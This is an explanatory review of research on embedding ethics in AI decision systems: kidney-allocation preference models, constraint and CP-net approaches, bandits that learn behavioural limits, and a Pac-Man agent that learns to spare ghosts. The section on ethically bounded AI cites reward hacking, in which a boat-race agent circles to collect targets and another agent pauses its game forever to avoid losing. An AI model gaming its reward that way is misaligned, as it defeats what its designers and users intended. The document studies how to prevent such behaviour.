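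The researchers fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. Among the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the model for nearly equal patients predicted best for 29 people, the model for two strong claims for 22, and a standard preference model for only five. A neural network predicted best for 30 but did worse than random guessing for the typical participant, probably because 20 answers were too few to train it.

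The gains over the standard model were modest. The paper's figures convert to a typical probability of about 43% for a participant's actual answer under the model in which people are undecided when the patients are nearly equal, compared with 41% under the standard model and 33% for a random guess. The improvement was larger in the group that could not flip a coin, at about 63% against 58%, which suggests that hidden indecision affects forced choices. But in that group the model in which people are undecided when the patients are very different did equally well, so the improved predictions do not establish why people were undecided.

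What an algorithm should do next depends on why people flip a coin. If they flip because they think a difference between patients should not count, the algorithm ought to ignore that difference or hold a lottery. If they flip because they don't want to be responsible for someone's death, their choice is weak evidence of which patient they think has the better claim.

The most recent fix starts from the rules people described in the interviews. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a two-stage model. It first learns an "editing rule" for each feature, which might ignore the feature, apply a threshold, or give less and less credit for each additional unit. It then combines the edited features, for instance by adding them up or counting how many favour each patient.

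Suppose a person values each year of life gained at 0.3 points and gives a single point for having any dependents. Patient A would gain ten years and has one dependent, while patient B would gain eight years and has three. After editing, both get one point for dependents, so the person chooses A, by 4 points to 3.4. A model that gave a point for every dependent would score B higher, by 5.4 to 4.

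Cousins and colleagues report that their models predicted people's kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models did. But predictive accuracy alone does not show that a model follows a person's actual reasoning. A stronger test would compare the editing rules the model learns for each person with that person's own explanations.

The model's form also leaves out some of what the interviewees described. The editing rule for a patient's feature can depend on that patient's other features, so it can express the view that dependents matter more when the patient is young, but it cannot depend on the other patient's features. Modeling a person who ignores a two-year difference in waiting time, or who looks at waiting time only when the patients are otherwise alike, would require a more complicated second stage than adding up points. Because the model learns one fixed rule from all of a person's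 answers, it also cannot represent someone who changes her mind halfway through the survey.

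## Ethical principles as constraints and preferences in group decisions

While the Duke researchers tried to learn moral priorities from people's answers, Francesca Rossi's team started from stated principles and asked how several people and machines could decide together without breaking them. Rossi worked with Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard; John Tasioulas, a philosopher at King's College London; Brent Venable of Tulane University, who also studied preferences and constraints; and Brian Williams of MIT, who worked on scheduling under uncertainty. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) sets out their plan in five pages and acknowledges the FLI grant. It won an award in AAAI's "Blue Sky" track (Wright, 2016, *Great Innovative Idea*). Like the 2017 Duke paper, it contains proposals rather than results.

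Preference aggregation is the step in a group decision where a rule turns the members' preferences over possible outcomes into a collective choice. Greene and colleagues argued that aggregating preferences alone can produce a choice that breaks ethical principles or safety limits. Suppose nine passengers in a self-driving minibus vote on the route. Four want a short cut past a school at well above the speed limit, three want the highway and two want a country road. If the option with the most votes wins, the minibus speeds past the school. The children there have no vote, and nothing in the rule accounts for the danger to them.

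Greene and colleagues asked whether a system could treat ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent. In the minibus, a tenth vote for the country road would not change the result, because speeding would still win with four votes to three for each of the other options. The team also wanted a system in which preferences never override ethical principles. A single extra vote cannot guarantee that, so the principles need a different role from the voters' preferences.

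### Hard and soft constraints

The team planned to express basic ethical "laws" as hard constraints, which are conditions that every acceptable outcome must satisfy. Under a hard constraint against killing, the system discards every plan in which someone dies, whatever its other advantages. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017), another output of the grant, matched this idea to deontological ethics. Any action that breaks a constraint is impermissible. The remaining actions are permissible, or obligatory if only one remains.

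A rule such as "don't kill" doesn't specify how to steer or brake. Greene and colleagues pointed out that the machine would have to understand which movements amount to killing in a given situation. Loreggia and colleagues suggested writing separate constraints for each domain, which would make the task smaller. Hard constraints can also conflict. If a car cannot avoid hitting one of two people, a constraint against killing may leave no acceptable plan. The 2016 proposal includes a "conflict resolution engine" for such cases but no design for it.

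An outcome can satisfy a soft constraint to a degree. The team wanted to use soft constraints for common-sense morality, with priorities that could depend on the context. A soft constraint could be broken if that led to more good overall.

To use soft constraints, a designer needs a set of scores, an ordering of the scores, and a rule for combining the scores from different constraints. The choice of rule can change the decision. Suppose one plan runs a red light and another involves five minor lapses, such as signalling late. In a fuzzy system, each constraint gives a score from 0 to 1, and a plan's overall score is its lowest. If the red light scores 0.1 and each lapse scores 0.7, the plan with five lapses ranks higher, by 0.7 to 0.1. In a weighted system, each breach has a penalty, and the plan with the lowest total penalty ranks highest. If the penalty is 9 for the red light and 2 for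 each lapse, the plan with the red light ranks higher, with a total of 9 against 10.

Loreggia and colleagues thought that weighted constraints suited utilitarianism, which adds up benefits and harms, and that fuzzy constraints suited the view that one ethical violation taints the whole option. They did not choose between the two, and said that deciding which properties a rule for combining ethical scores should have was a fundamental question.

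### Limits on risk

A self-driving car cannot promise that it will never injure anyone. A hard constraint against any possibility of injury would therefore keep it parked. Greene and colleagues proposed chance constraints, which limit the probability of breaking an ethical law:

P(the plan breaks the law) ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the largest acceptable risk. If Δ is one in a million and the quickest route carries a risk of three in a million, the planner rejects that route and takes the quickest one within the limit. The team planned to develop software that would find such plans using a model of the uncertainty in the environment. They took encouragement from space missions, where planners already schedule activities to be as robust as possible against malfunctions.

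The team did not propose a value for Δ, and choosing one is a moral decision. A limit for one trip also differs from a limit for a fleet. If each trip has a one-in-a-million risk of a violation, a fleet that makes a million independent trips has about a 63% chance of at least one. The project's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute, describe a central system that controls many self-driving cars and list safety for the entire system as a concern. A chance constraint also depends on the model used to calculate the risk. If the model underestimates how often children run into the road, a plan's actual risk can exceed the limit even when its calculated risk does not.

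### Fusion in place of aggregation

To combine all these parts, Greene and colleagues proposed replacing preference aggregation with "fusion". This operation would keep the agents' preferences consistent with their moral values, the ethical principles and the system's safety constraints. They described what fusion should achieve but gave no procedure for it.

The missing procedure matters because the order of the steps can change the outcome. If the minibus counts the votes and then rules out speeding, the highway wins by three votes to two. If it rules out speeding before the vote, the four passengers who wanted the short cut have to choose again, and the country road wins by six to three if they all prefer it to the highway. Both procedures obey the rule against speeding, so a designer can't use the rule to choose between them.

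Rossi gave a fuller sketch in *Moral Preferences*, the slides for a 2016 talk at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute colloquium. In it, every agent has both an ethical ordering and a preference ordering of the options, and the system brings in shared ethical principles and a social ethics ordering before deciding. As a test, she suggested that the collective choice should become more moral if one person adopts a more moral ordering.

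Ordinary voting can fail this test. Suppose the country road is the most ethical option and speeding past the school the least, and the two passengers who now vote for the country road used to vote for the highway. Back then, the highway won by five votes to four. When those two became more scrupulous and switched to the country road, they split the vote against speeding, and speeding won. Ruling out speeding before the vote would prevent this failure, but a less ethical option that isn't forbidden could still win in the same way.

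The table separates the tools that existed in 2016 from what the team still had to develop.

| Part | Existing tools | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints | A formal language and methods for solving problems | Ethical laws in a form that a machine can apply |
| Soft constraints | Formal systems of scores and costs | Priorities for common-sense morality and a way to resolve conflicts |
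| Chance constraints | Risk-bounded planning | Planning software that caps the risk of breaking ethical laws |
| Fusion | Voting rules for preferences | The operation itself |

According to the project summary in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (Kumar, 2016), the researchers also planned to develop methods for learning ethical principles and predicting violations. Fusion seems to have remained an idea, since Rossi and Mattei (2019), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, called the 2016 paper an initial approach and asked how to turn it into concrete processes for teams of people and machines. By then the researchers had made more progress on the narrower question of how far a person's preferences are from an ethical ordering of the same options.

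### A driver's CP-net and an ethical one

The kind of soft constraint described above requires numbers. Loreggia and colleagues noted that people can find numbers a cumbersome way to express even mundane preferences, and may find them more cumbersome still for ethical requirements. They were therefore drawn to conditional preference networks (CP-nets), which Craig Boutilier and colleagues described in 2004. A CP-net is a compact diagram of conditional preferences, such as "on a country road, slow is better than fast".

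A CP-net has a set of features, each with a few possible values. An arrow from one feature to another means preferences about the second depend on the value of the first. Each feature has a table that ranks its values for every combination of values of the features it depends on. The rankings apply when all other features stay the same.

Suppose a trip has two features, the road and the speed. A driver prefers a country road to a highway, and she prefers to go slowly on a country road but fast on a highway. An ethical CP-net for the same trip also ranks the country road above the highway, but it always ranks slow above fast.

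The analyst ranks whole trips by changing one feature at a time. A change to a less preferred value is a worsening flip, and one trip ranks above another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. The driver's chain runs through all four trips, from best to worst: slow on the country road, fast on the country road, fast on the highway, slow on the highway. In the ethical CP-net, a fast trip on the country road and a slow trip on the highway are incomparable, because each is better in one feature and worse in the other, so no chain connects them.

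| Position | Driver's ordering | Ethical ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Country road, slow | Country road, slow |
| Middle | Country road, fast; then highway, fast | Country road, fast; highway, slow (incomparable) |
| Worst | Highway, slow | Highway, fast |

### Counting disagreements

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1974 that morality requires judgment among preferences. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable suggested in 2017 that a system could judge preference orderings by their distance from a reference "moral CP-net", but said that nobody had adequately explored such a distance. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) defined one. The project's slides had listed "morality as a distance between preference orderings" as a future direction, but the paper does not acknowledge the FLI grant, so it counts as follow-on work here.

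The distance between two CP-nets is adapted from the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. A pair adds 1 if the CP-nets rank it in opposite orders, and 0 if they rank it the same way or both leave it unranked. If only one CP-net ranks the pair, it adds a penalty *p* of at least 0.5 but less than 1. If *p* were below 0.5, the measure would not be a proper distance, because going from one ordering to another through a third could be shorter than going directly. Keeping *p* below 1 makes a missing ranking count less than a reversed one.

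| Pair of trips | Driver prefers | Ethical CP-net ranks higher | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country slow, country fast | Country slow | Country slow | 0 |
| Country slow, highway slow | Country slow | Country slow | 0 |
| Country slow, highway fast | Country slow | Country slow | 0 |
| Country fast, highway fast | Country fast | Country fast | 0 |
| Country fast, highway slow | Country fast | Neither | *p* |
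| Highway fast, highway slow | Highway fast | Highway slow | 1 |

The two orderings rank one pair in opposite ways, which adds 1 to the distance, and only the driver ranks another pair, which adds *p*. Loreggia and colleagues used *p* = 0.5 in their experiment, which makes the total 1.5. Dividing by the number of pairs that at least one CP-net ranks, which here is all six, gives a distance of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (identical orderings) to 1 (opposite orderings).

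### Faster estimates

The exact count soon takes a lot of computation, because each added two-valued feature doubles the number of outcomes. Ten features give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs. Loreggia and colleagues showed that, for CP-nets in general, no fast method can even decide whether the distance is zero unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

They therefore designed two estimates that work from the preference tables without listing every outcome. The first, O-CPD, requires both CP-nets to fit a single order of features in which no feature depends on a later one. It fills in both CP-nets so that their tables have the same rows, then adds up the effect of every row that differs. If there are *m* features, and a row belongs to a feature with *f* features after it and *k* features that it depends on, then

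O-CPD = (sum of 2^(f + m − 1 − k) over the differing rows) / (2^(m − 1) × (2^m − 1)).

In the driving example, only the row for speed on a highway differs. With *m* = 2, *f* = 0 and *k* = 1, O-CPD is 1/6, or about 0.17, while the true distance is 0.25. The estimate is too low because O-CPD in effect ranks every pair, including those a CP-net does not rank. Road comes before speed in the order, so O-CPD puts the fast trip on the country road above the slow trip on the highway, which happens to match the driver's preference.

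The other estimate, I-CPD, does not need a shared order of features. It gives 0.2 in this example.

The researchers tested both estimates on randomly generated CP-nets with two to nine features, because they lacked real data. At nine features, the exact distance between two CP-nets took about 33 seconds to compute, and either estimate took 27 milliseconds. When used to determine which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, O-CPD was wrong about 9% of the time and I-CPD about 13%. Both did better than simple comparisons of the tables.

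The claim that the average error is never more than 10% doesn't rule out larger individual errors. The formula averages the signed errors, so an estimate that is 30% too high for one pair and 30% too low for another has an average error of zero. The error in a single decision can also be far from the average. In the driving example, O-CPD is a third too low.

Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMetric*, later trained a neural network to estimate the distance. The network receives the arrows and tables of two CP-nets and outputs a number, or one of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1. For each number of features from four to seven, the researchers generated 1,000 random CP-nets, trained the network on pairs drawn from 900 of them and tested it on pairs from the other 100, repeating this with ten different splits. (With three features, only 488 different CP-nets exist.)

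At seven features, the network's average error on the 0-to-1 scale was about 0.025, compared with 0.037 for I-CPD. It was also more than 30 times faster in a test of which of two CP-nets was closer to a third CP-net. At choosing an interval, it was clearly more accurate than I-CPD for small CP-nets but only barely at seven features, where its average error was 0.33 of an interval and I-CPD's was 0.334.

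These tests provide little evidence about the cases that matter most for ethics, those with distances near zero, where a system would have to decide whether someone's preferences are close enough to the ethical ordering. Two random CP-nets are seldom almost identical, so the network was given few such examples. When the researchers balanced the training data across distances in a preliminary experiment, performance became much worse. Labelling each training pair also requires calculating the exact distance, which is the slow calculation the network is supposed to avoid.

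### When preferences are too far from ethics

Rossi and Nicholas Mattei, a co-author of the distance papers, described how a system could use the distance between a person's CP-net and the ethical one. If the distance is below a threshold, the system follows the person's preferences. If it is above the threshold, the system goes through the person's ordering until it finds an acceptable compromise. A separate threshold, on the distance between decisions, determines which compromises are acceptable.

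Suppose the limit on the distance between CP-nets is 0.3. The driver's distance is 0.25, so the system follows her preferences and takes the country road slowly, which is also the best trip in the ethical ordering. Now suppose the country road is closed. Her best remaining trip is fast on the highway, the worst of the four ethically. Her CP-net hasn't changed, so the system would still allow it. With a limit of 0.2, the system would check each trip and could reject the fast one and choose the slow one. The distance describes her preferences across all possible trips, but the system should judge whether the trip she is about to take is ethical.

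A system could avoid this problem by checking every decision, even when the person's CP-net is close to the ethical one. It would then have little need for the distance between CP-nets when choosing an action, though that distance could still measure how far someone's preferences tend to depart from the principles.

Loreggia (2018), in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, reported an experiment in which following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions by the person's own standards. Whether the decisions are also morally good depends on the ethical CP-net.

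The two-threshold rule also concerns one person, whereas the 2016 paper was about groups. Loreggia and colleagues did prove that their distance, O-CPD, can justify a method in which a group votes on one feature at a time. The winner is the outcome that would win in the most similar election where everyone agreed. This shows that the vote represents the group's preferences in a reasonable way, but those preferences may still be unethical.

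A system has to check the group's decision as well as each member's preferences, because a group can vote to break more rules than any of its members would alone. Suppose three passengers vote on whether to keep to the speed limit, leave a safe gap and stop at amber lights. The first would keep only the amber-light rule, the second only the speed limit, and the third only the safe gap. A vote on each rule in turn would go two to one for breaking it. If the three preferences are independent, each passenger's exact distance from an ethical CP-net that keeps all the rules is 0.625, while the group's is 1, the maximum.

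### Grave breaches and trivial ones

The distance counts reversed pairs and doesn't measure how much harm a preference could do. The table compares three drivers with the same ethical CP-net as before.

| Driver | Exact distance | O-CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the country road; slow there but fast on the highway | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Prefers the country road; always fast | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Prefers the highway; always slow | 0.50 | 0.67 |

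By the exact measure, a driver who always wants to go fast is no further from the ethical ordering than one who wants to drive slowly on the highway. O-CPD places the slow driver twice as far from it as the fast one, because road comes before speed in the order of features. Putting speed first would reverse those two results, but that order can't be used for the first driver, whose preferred speed depends on the road.

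Loreggia and colleagues noted that a difference in an earlier feature adds more to O-CPD than a difference in a later one. A designer could use this to represent moral gravity by putting the gravest matters first, though the researchers did not propose doing so. With ten independent two-valued features, the first contributes 512/1,023 to the distance, the next 256/1,023, and so on down to 1/1,023 for the last. A single disagreement about the first feature therefore outweighs disagreements about all nine others, by 512 to 511. The scheme is rigid, because the second feature would also outweigh the remaining eight together, whether or not that is morally right.

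Conditional preferences create another problem, because O-CPD halves the weight of a disagreement about a rule for each yes-or-no condition on that rule. A preference for not braking when a child is in the road, it is night, and the surface is wet would count for only an eighth as much as a preference for never braking. Some of the worst things a car can do happen only in rare combinations of circumstances, so O-CPD gives less weight to disagreements about them.

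Part of the difficulty comes from the CP-net itself. Many people would say that speeding is worse than taking the highway, so a slow trip on the highway should rank above a fast one on the country road. A plain CP-net with these two features cannot express that view while also ranking the country road above the highway and slow above fast. Loreggia and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that CP-nets cannot represent every ordering. Soft constraints can represent any partial order, and Greene and colleagues also mentioned UCP networks, which add utilities to a CP-net. Either would let a designer record how bad a breach is, but would bring back the numbers that CP-nets avoid.

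The team's best reply is that the 2016 proposal did not rely on a distance measure to rule out grave breaches. Hard constraints would exclude them first, and softer priorities would govern the remaining options. But the two-threshold rule that Rossi and Mattei described uses only CP-nets, so it lacks this protection. Other researchers have since worked on part of the problem of combining constraints with CP-nets. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) defines a similarity between CP-nets when constraints make some outcomes infeasible, with recommender systems among its intended uses.

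### Who writes the ethical CP-net

Rossi and Mattei asked who should decide the ethical boundary but did not answer the question. They added that ethical standards differ between cultures and change over time, and wondered whether human values suit machines that lack guilt and empathy. Rossi had said in her 2016 slides that eliciting people's preferences is already very difficult and that eliciting a moral ordering seems even harder. The work also grows quickly with the number of features a preference depends on. With five yes-or-no features, someone has to fill in a table of 32 rows.

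The team's papers and slides suggest several possible authors for the ethical principles. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable wanted to model what people, or perhaps a majority of them, would consider ethical in an artificial agent. This would give the public a say, but a majority can share a prejudice, an objection that Conitzer raised about the Duke method. For self-driving cars and navigation, the project's slides propose principles close to the level of implementation, which manufacturers would adopt. Such principles would be easier to program, but whoever drafted them would have great influence over other people's safety.

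Ethical principles could also come from the law. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) treats a legal obligation as a social preference for situations in which people comply with it, and a liberty as indifference between two options. CP-nets suit this purpose because they can also include instructions for what to do after a violation. For example, an ethical CP-net could rank driving slowly above driving fast, but add that a driver who does go fast should leave a longer gap. A recognised authority has already made the legal rules, which is an advantage, but they do not cover every moral question, and someone still has to translate them into features and tables.

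If several people write ethical CP-nets and disagree, the designers have to aggregate those too, which is the problem the team began with. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple method comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best result for a broad class of CP-nets. This guarantee covers only how well the result fits the input CP-nets. The designers still have to decide whose ethical views to include, and whether a principle such as not endangering children should be open to a vote at all.

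## Agents that learn ethical limits from examples

Rossi also promised methods for learning ethical principles as part of her project. To write a principle as a constraint or a CP-net, someone has to know it and put it in a formal language. A parent, for example, may find it easier to say yes or no to particular films than to write a general rule about what her children can watch. Rossi was on leave from Padova at the technology company IBM in 2018, when she and her colleagues described two systems that learn limits from examples. One recommends films and drug doses, and the other plays Pac-Man.

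Neither paper acknowledges the FLI grant. The 2018 version of the recommendation paper lists no funder, and the acknowledgments in the Pac-Man paper list only two colleagues. In the project slides FLI published, the team promises work on learning but lists no publication about it. Both papers came out in September 2018, just after FLI's end date for multi-year grants, so the team probably did some of the work during the grant period. But the timing doesn't show that FLI paid for it, and both papers count as follow-on work.

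### Teaching a recommender what is off limits

The recommendation system is a kind of bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide her plays between trying different machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In a contextual bandit, she also sees some information before each play, and the best machine may depend on it. Similarly, a program that recommends films has some information about the films and users, but it receives ratings only for the films it recommends.

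The program describes each situation by a list of numbers *c*, the context. It assumes that option *k*'s expected reward is μ_k · *c*, where μ_k is a set of weights it has to learn. A common method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible weights for each option. It draws one set at random from each range, picks the option with the highest predicted reward, and updates that option's range after seeing the result. The range is wide for options the program has rarely tried, so a draw sometimes predicts a high reward for one of them and the program tries it again.

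Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, put a teaching phase before this process. The program makes a series of choices, and after each one a teacher tells it whether the choice was allowed. From the answers it learns a second set of weights, the constrained policy, which predicts whether a choice is permitted. The teacher then leaves. In the online phase the program sees only rewards, and it picks the option with the highest value of

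σ × (predicted reward) + (1 − σ) × (predicted permission).

With σ = 0 the program follows only what the teacher taught it, and with σ = 1 it follows only rewards. In the film experiment, the program received a film and chose which user to recommend it to. Suppose the film is a horror film. For a 14-year-old, the program predicts a reward of 0.9 and permission of 0.1. For a 40-year-old, it predicts a reward of 0.6 and permission of 0.9. With σ = 0.25, the 14-year-old scores 0.30 and the 40-year-old 0.825, so the program recommends the film to the 40-year-old. With σ = 0.75, the scores are 0.70 and 0.675, so it recommends the film to the 14-year-old.

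Greene and colleagues had wanted preferences never to override ethical principles. This formula guarantees that when rewards stay between 0 and 1, every prediction of permission is exactly 1 or 0, and σ is below 0.5. Real predictions are less exact, so a high reward can sometimes outweigh a ban.

### How often the recommender broke the rules

For the film test, Balakrishnan and colleagues took 100 users and 1,000 films from MovieLens, a public collection of ratings, and filled in the missing ratings with an algorithm. The data contain no ethical limits, so the researchers created them by giving the users random ages in line with the US population and listing the genres that each age group could not see. A film was off limits if any of its genres was on the list for the user's age group. The table shows the results of 50,000 recommendations after 100,000 rounds of teaching in which the program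 tried choices at random. Regret is the average reward lost per recommendation, compared with the best possible choice.

| Setting | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| σ = 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |
| Program given the exact rules | 0.229 | 0 |

With σ = 0.25, the program never broke a rule and lost slightly less reward than one that knew the rules from the start. The two are best treated as tied on reward, because the regret of the program with the exact rules varied between 0.215 and 0.229 across tests that differed only in the amount of teaching, which it did not need. After only 5,000 rounds, or about 50 per user, the program with σ = 0.25 broke the rules 258 times, in about 0.5% of its recommendations.

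How the program chose what to ask made a surprising difference. When it used Thompson sampling in the teaching phase, it still committed 542 violations at σ = 0.25 after 100,000 rounds, and more teaching did not reliably help. A likely reason is that Thompson sampling steers the program toward choices the teacher approves of, so it learns less about the ones she would reject.

The second test concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and is hard to dose. The program earned a reward for choosing the right dose. Balakrishnan and colleagues added two invented features, scattered at random among the patients, and a rule that nobody with both should get the drug. After 50,000 teaching examples, the program with σ = 0.25 made about 1,500 errors in 20,000 trials, with regret similar to that of a program given the rule. The researchers report nearly 20,000 errors for the other programs,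 which would mean an error on almost every patient, even though the rule covered only those with both features. They do not say how many patients had both, so the error rate among those patients could be much higher than the overall 7.5%.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also proved upper bounds on regret, but none on the number of violations. The chance constraints in the 2016 proposal would have capped the risk of breaking an ethical law, whereas in their method the designer sets σ and finds out afterwards how often the program breaks the rules.

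### Two policies for Pac-Man

A recommendation is a single choice, but a car or a robot makes a long series of choices that affect one another. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run, and the resulting strategy is called a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them.

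*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) combined the two in the video game Pac-Man. The player gets 10 points for each dot eaten and 500 for clearing the maze, but loses 500 if caught by a ghost and one point at every step. Two capsules make the ghosts "scared" for a short time, during which Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbade eating ghosts, a rule the agent had to learn from examples.

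The researchers would have preferred examples from human players but generated theirs by computer. They trained a player with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error, and recorded 100 games. The learning algorithm counts how often four events occur in these games, giving later events less weight. It then searches for rewards under which the best policy would produce similar counts. The search can find several sets of rewards, and the designer picks one by looking at how an agent behaves under each.

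| Event | Points in the game | Learned from ordinary play (× 1,000) | Learned from play that spares ghosts (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| Clearing the maze | 500 | 138.80 | 55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 282.49 | −970.59 |
| Being caught | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

Noothigattu and colleagues trained one policy on the game's own points and another on the rewards in the last column. Over 100 games, the first averaged 1,676 points out of a possible 2,170. The second averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts is 1,370.

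A bandit called the orchestrator then chooses which of the two policies makes each move. Its context is a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost. During training, the orchestrator receives this reward for its choice:

λ(r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R).

Here r_C is the learned reward for the move, and r_R is the number of points the move earns in the game. V_C and V_R are the two policies' estimates of future reward from the next position, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With λ = 0 the orchestrator always uses the point-scoring policy, and with λ = 1 it always uses the constrained one.

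Between these extremes, the behaviour changed abruptly. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22. A rough calculation explains where the threshold lies. The researchers rescaled the learned rewards to the scale of the game's points, which makes the penalty for eating a ghost about 930. If later rewards are ignored, eating a ghost is worth 200(1 − λ) − 930λ, which is zero at about λ = 0.18.

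The safe setting for λ therefore depends on how many points the forbidden act earns. If a ghost were worth 2,000 points and the examples stayed the same, the threshold by the same calculation would be about 0.46, even with the learned rewards rescaled again. An agent trained with λ = 0.4, the value in the team's demonstration video, would probably start eating ghosts.

At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the point-scoring policy while no ghost was scared, since the agent could not break the rule then, and to switch to the constrained policy as soon as Pac-Man ate a capsule. The team combined two policies, instead of training a single one on the sum of the two rewards, so that an observer could see which policy was in use at each moment. The observer still may not know the reason for a particular move.

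The orchestrator had little to improve in this game because the constrained policy already came within about 100 points of the maximum for a player who spares ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues argued that an agent should not rely on that policy alone, since people may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at scoring points.

### Is sparing ghosts an ethical limit?

The work appeared again in 2019 as "Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration", though the experiment had no more ethical content than before. Ghosts in Pac-Man have no interests, and the team chose the ban on eating them to demonstrate its method. A ban on entering the left half of the maze would have worked as well. The experiment was a fair test of whether an agent can learn a limit that lowers its score, and the agent did learn one.

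Moral learning also involves working out which features matter. The algorithm avoided much of this work because its designers set it to count ghosts eaten, so it had to learn only how bad eating them was. They also gave the orchestrator the distance to the nearest scared ghost. In the kidney interviews, by contrast, people disagreed about which features should count and changed their minds about some of them.

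An observer also can't tell from the agent's behaviour which principle it is following. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same game, by then known as "Vegan Pac-Man", but gives the agent explicit norms requiring benevolence. These more complex norms produced the same behaviour as the simple ban on eating ghosts, although the two could require different things in another game.

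Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object more basically that behaviour can count as moral only by some moral standard, and that reinforcement learning would naturally express this standard as a separate moral reward. The constrained policy has no such reward. It is trained to clear the maze and avoid being caught as well as to spare ghosts, so a high score under its learned rewards reflects both good play and good conduct. They conclude that there is "no principled basis" for classifying its behaviour as moral.

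The objection is right about the policy, but a designer could partly fix the problem. The learned reward is a sum of four terms, and only the ghost term concerns the ban. Separating that term from the others would give something closer to a moral reward. However, someone would have to decide which terms are moral, and the ghost term's value would still reflect the points the demonstrator gave up.

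### Ethically bounded AI

Rossi and Mattei called the general programme behind these systems "ethically bounded AI". They wanted AI systems to be free to find creative ways to reach a goal, but only within ethical limits. They wanted these limits because a system can earn its reward in ways its designers never intended, a problem that also concerns AI safety researchers. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat race went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing. In another, an agent paused its game indefinitely to avoid losing.

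Rossi and Mattei presented the CP-net work as a top-down approach and the bandits as a bottom-up one. In both, the limits and the goals have the same form, which makes them easy to compare. They wanted future designers to be able to mix forms, for example by placing written rules around a learned goal, but said nobody yet knew how to measure the gap between limits and goals in different forms. They also hoped for systems that would keep their ethical properties when engineers connected them. If that proved impossible, they wanted engineers to be able to infer at least something about the whole from the behaviour of its parts.

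It was also unclear how much weight limits should have against goals. To address this, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) replaced the group's earlier bandit with a psychological model of human choice, in which attention shifts between the goal and the limits until one action has enough support.

People often prefer a compromise to either extreme, and this psychological model can reproduce that preference where a weighted average of the two policies cannot. Suppose the goal-seeking policy would choose three actions with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. However a designer weights the two policies, the middle action has a probability of exactly 1/3, and at least one of the others is at least as likely.

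In 100 randomly generated grids, agents using the model took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than agents using a weighted average. But the demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy, and Glazier and colleagues had not yet run their planned experiments with people. The claim that the model makes trade-offs as people do therefore relied on earlier psychology research. Even a close match to people would not make the trade-offs ethical, because the model is designed to reproduce people's irrational choices too.

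### Situations the examples never showed

The agent that paused its game illustrates a difficulty for the whole programme. A teacher can reject only the conduct she sees, and few would think to reject an endless pause. Examples of good play might help, because no skilled player pauses for ever. But the learner must then decide whether an act is missing from the examples because it is forbidden or because nobody needed it.

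The film recommender passed a mild test of this kind. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained it on one set of films and tested it on others, but the new films had the same genre labels and the users were the same people. The program learned separate weights for each user rather than a rule about age. If a new 14-year-old joined, it could not use what it had learned about other teenagers to protect her. A teacher would first have to judge some recommendations made to her.

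Noothigattu and colleagues trained and tested their agent in a single maze. They also suggested that the agent could use ordinary reinforcement learning in situations where demonstrations are too dangerous or costly to obtain. It would then be relying on game points in situations where nobody had shown it the limits.

Several members of the group later criticised the Pac-Man method. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) wrote that it does not let designers extract the constraints and transfer them to another setting. This is slightly too harsh, since anyone can read the large penalty for ghosts in the learned rewards, but Noothigattu and colleagues had not tried the method elsewhere. The 2022 paper lists the US National Science Foundation and IBM as funders, so it is also follow-on work.

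The newer method assumes that the ordinary reward is already known. It estimates the total reward that best explains the demonstrations and treats the difference as a penalty:

penalty = ordinary reward − reward inferred from the demonstrations.

This also partly answers Knoks and Slavkovik's objection, because it separates the limits from the agent's other goals. The penalties can apply to places, actions or features such as the colour of a square. If blue squares carry a penalty in one grid, the agent can expect the same in a grid where they are in different places.

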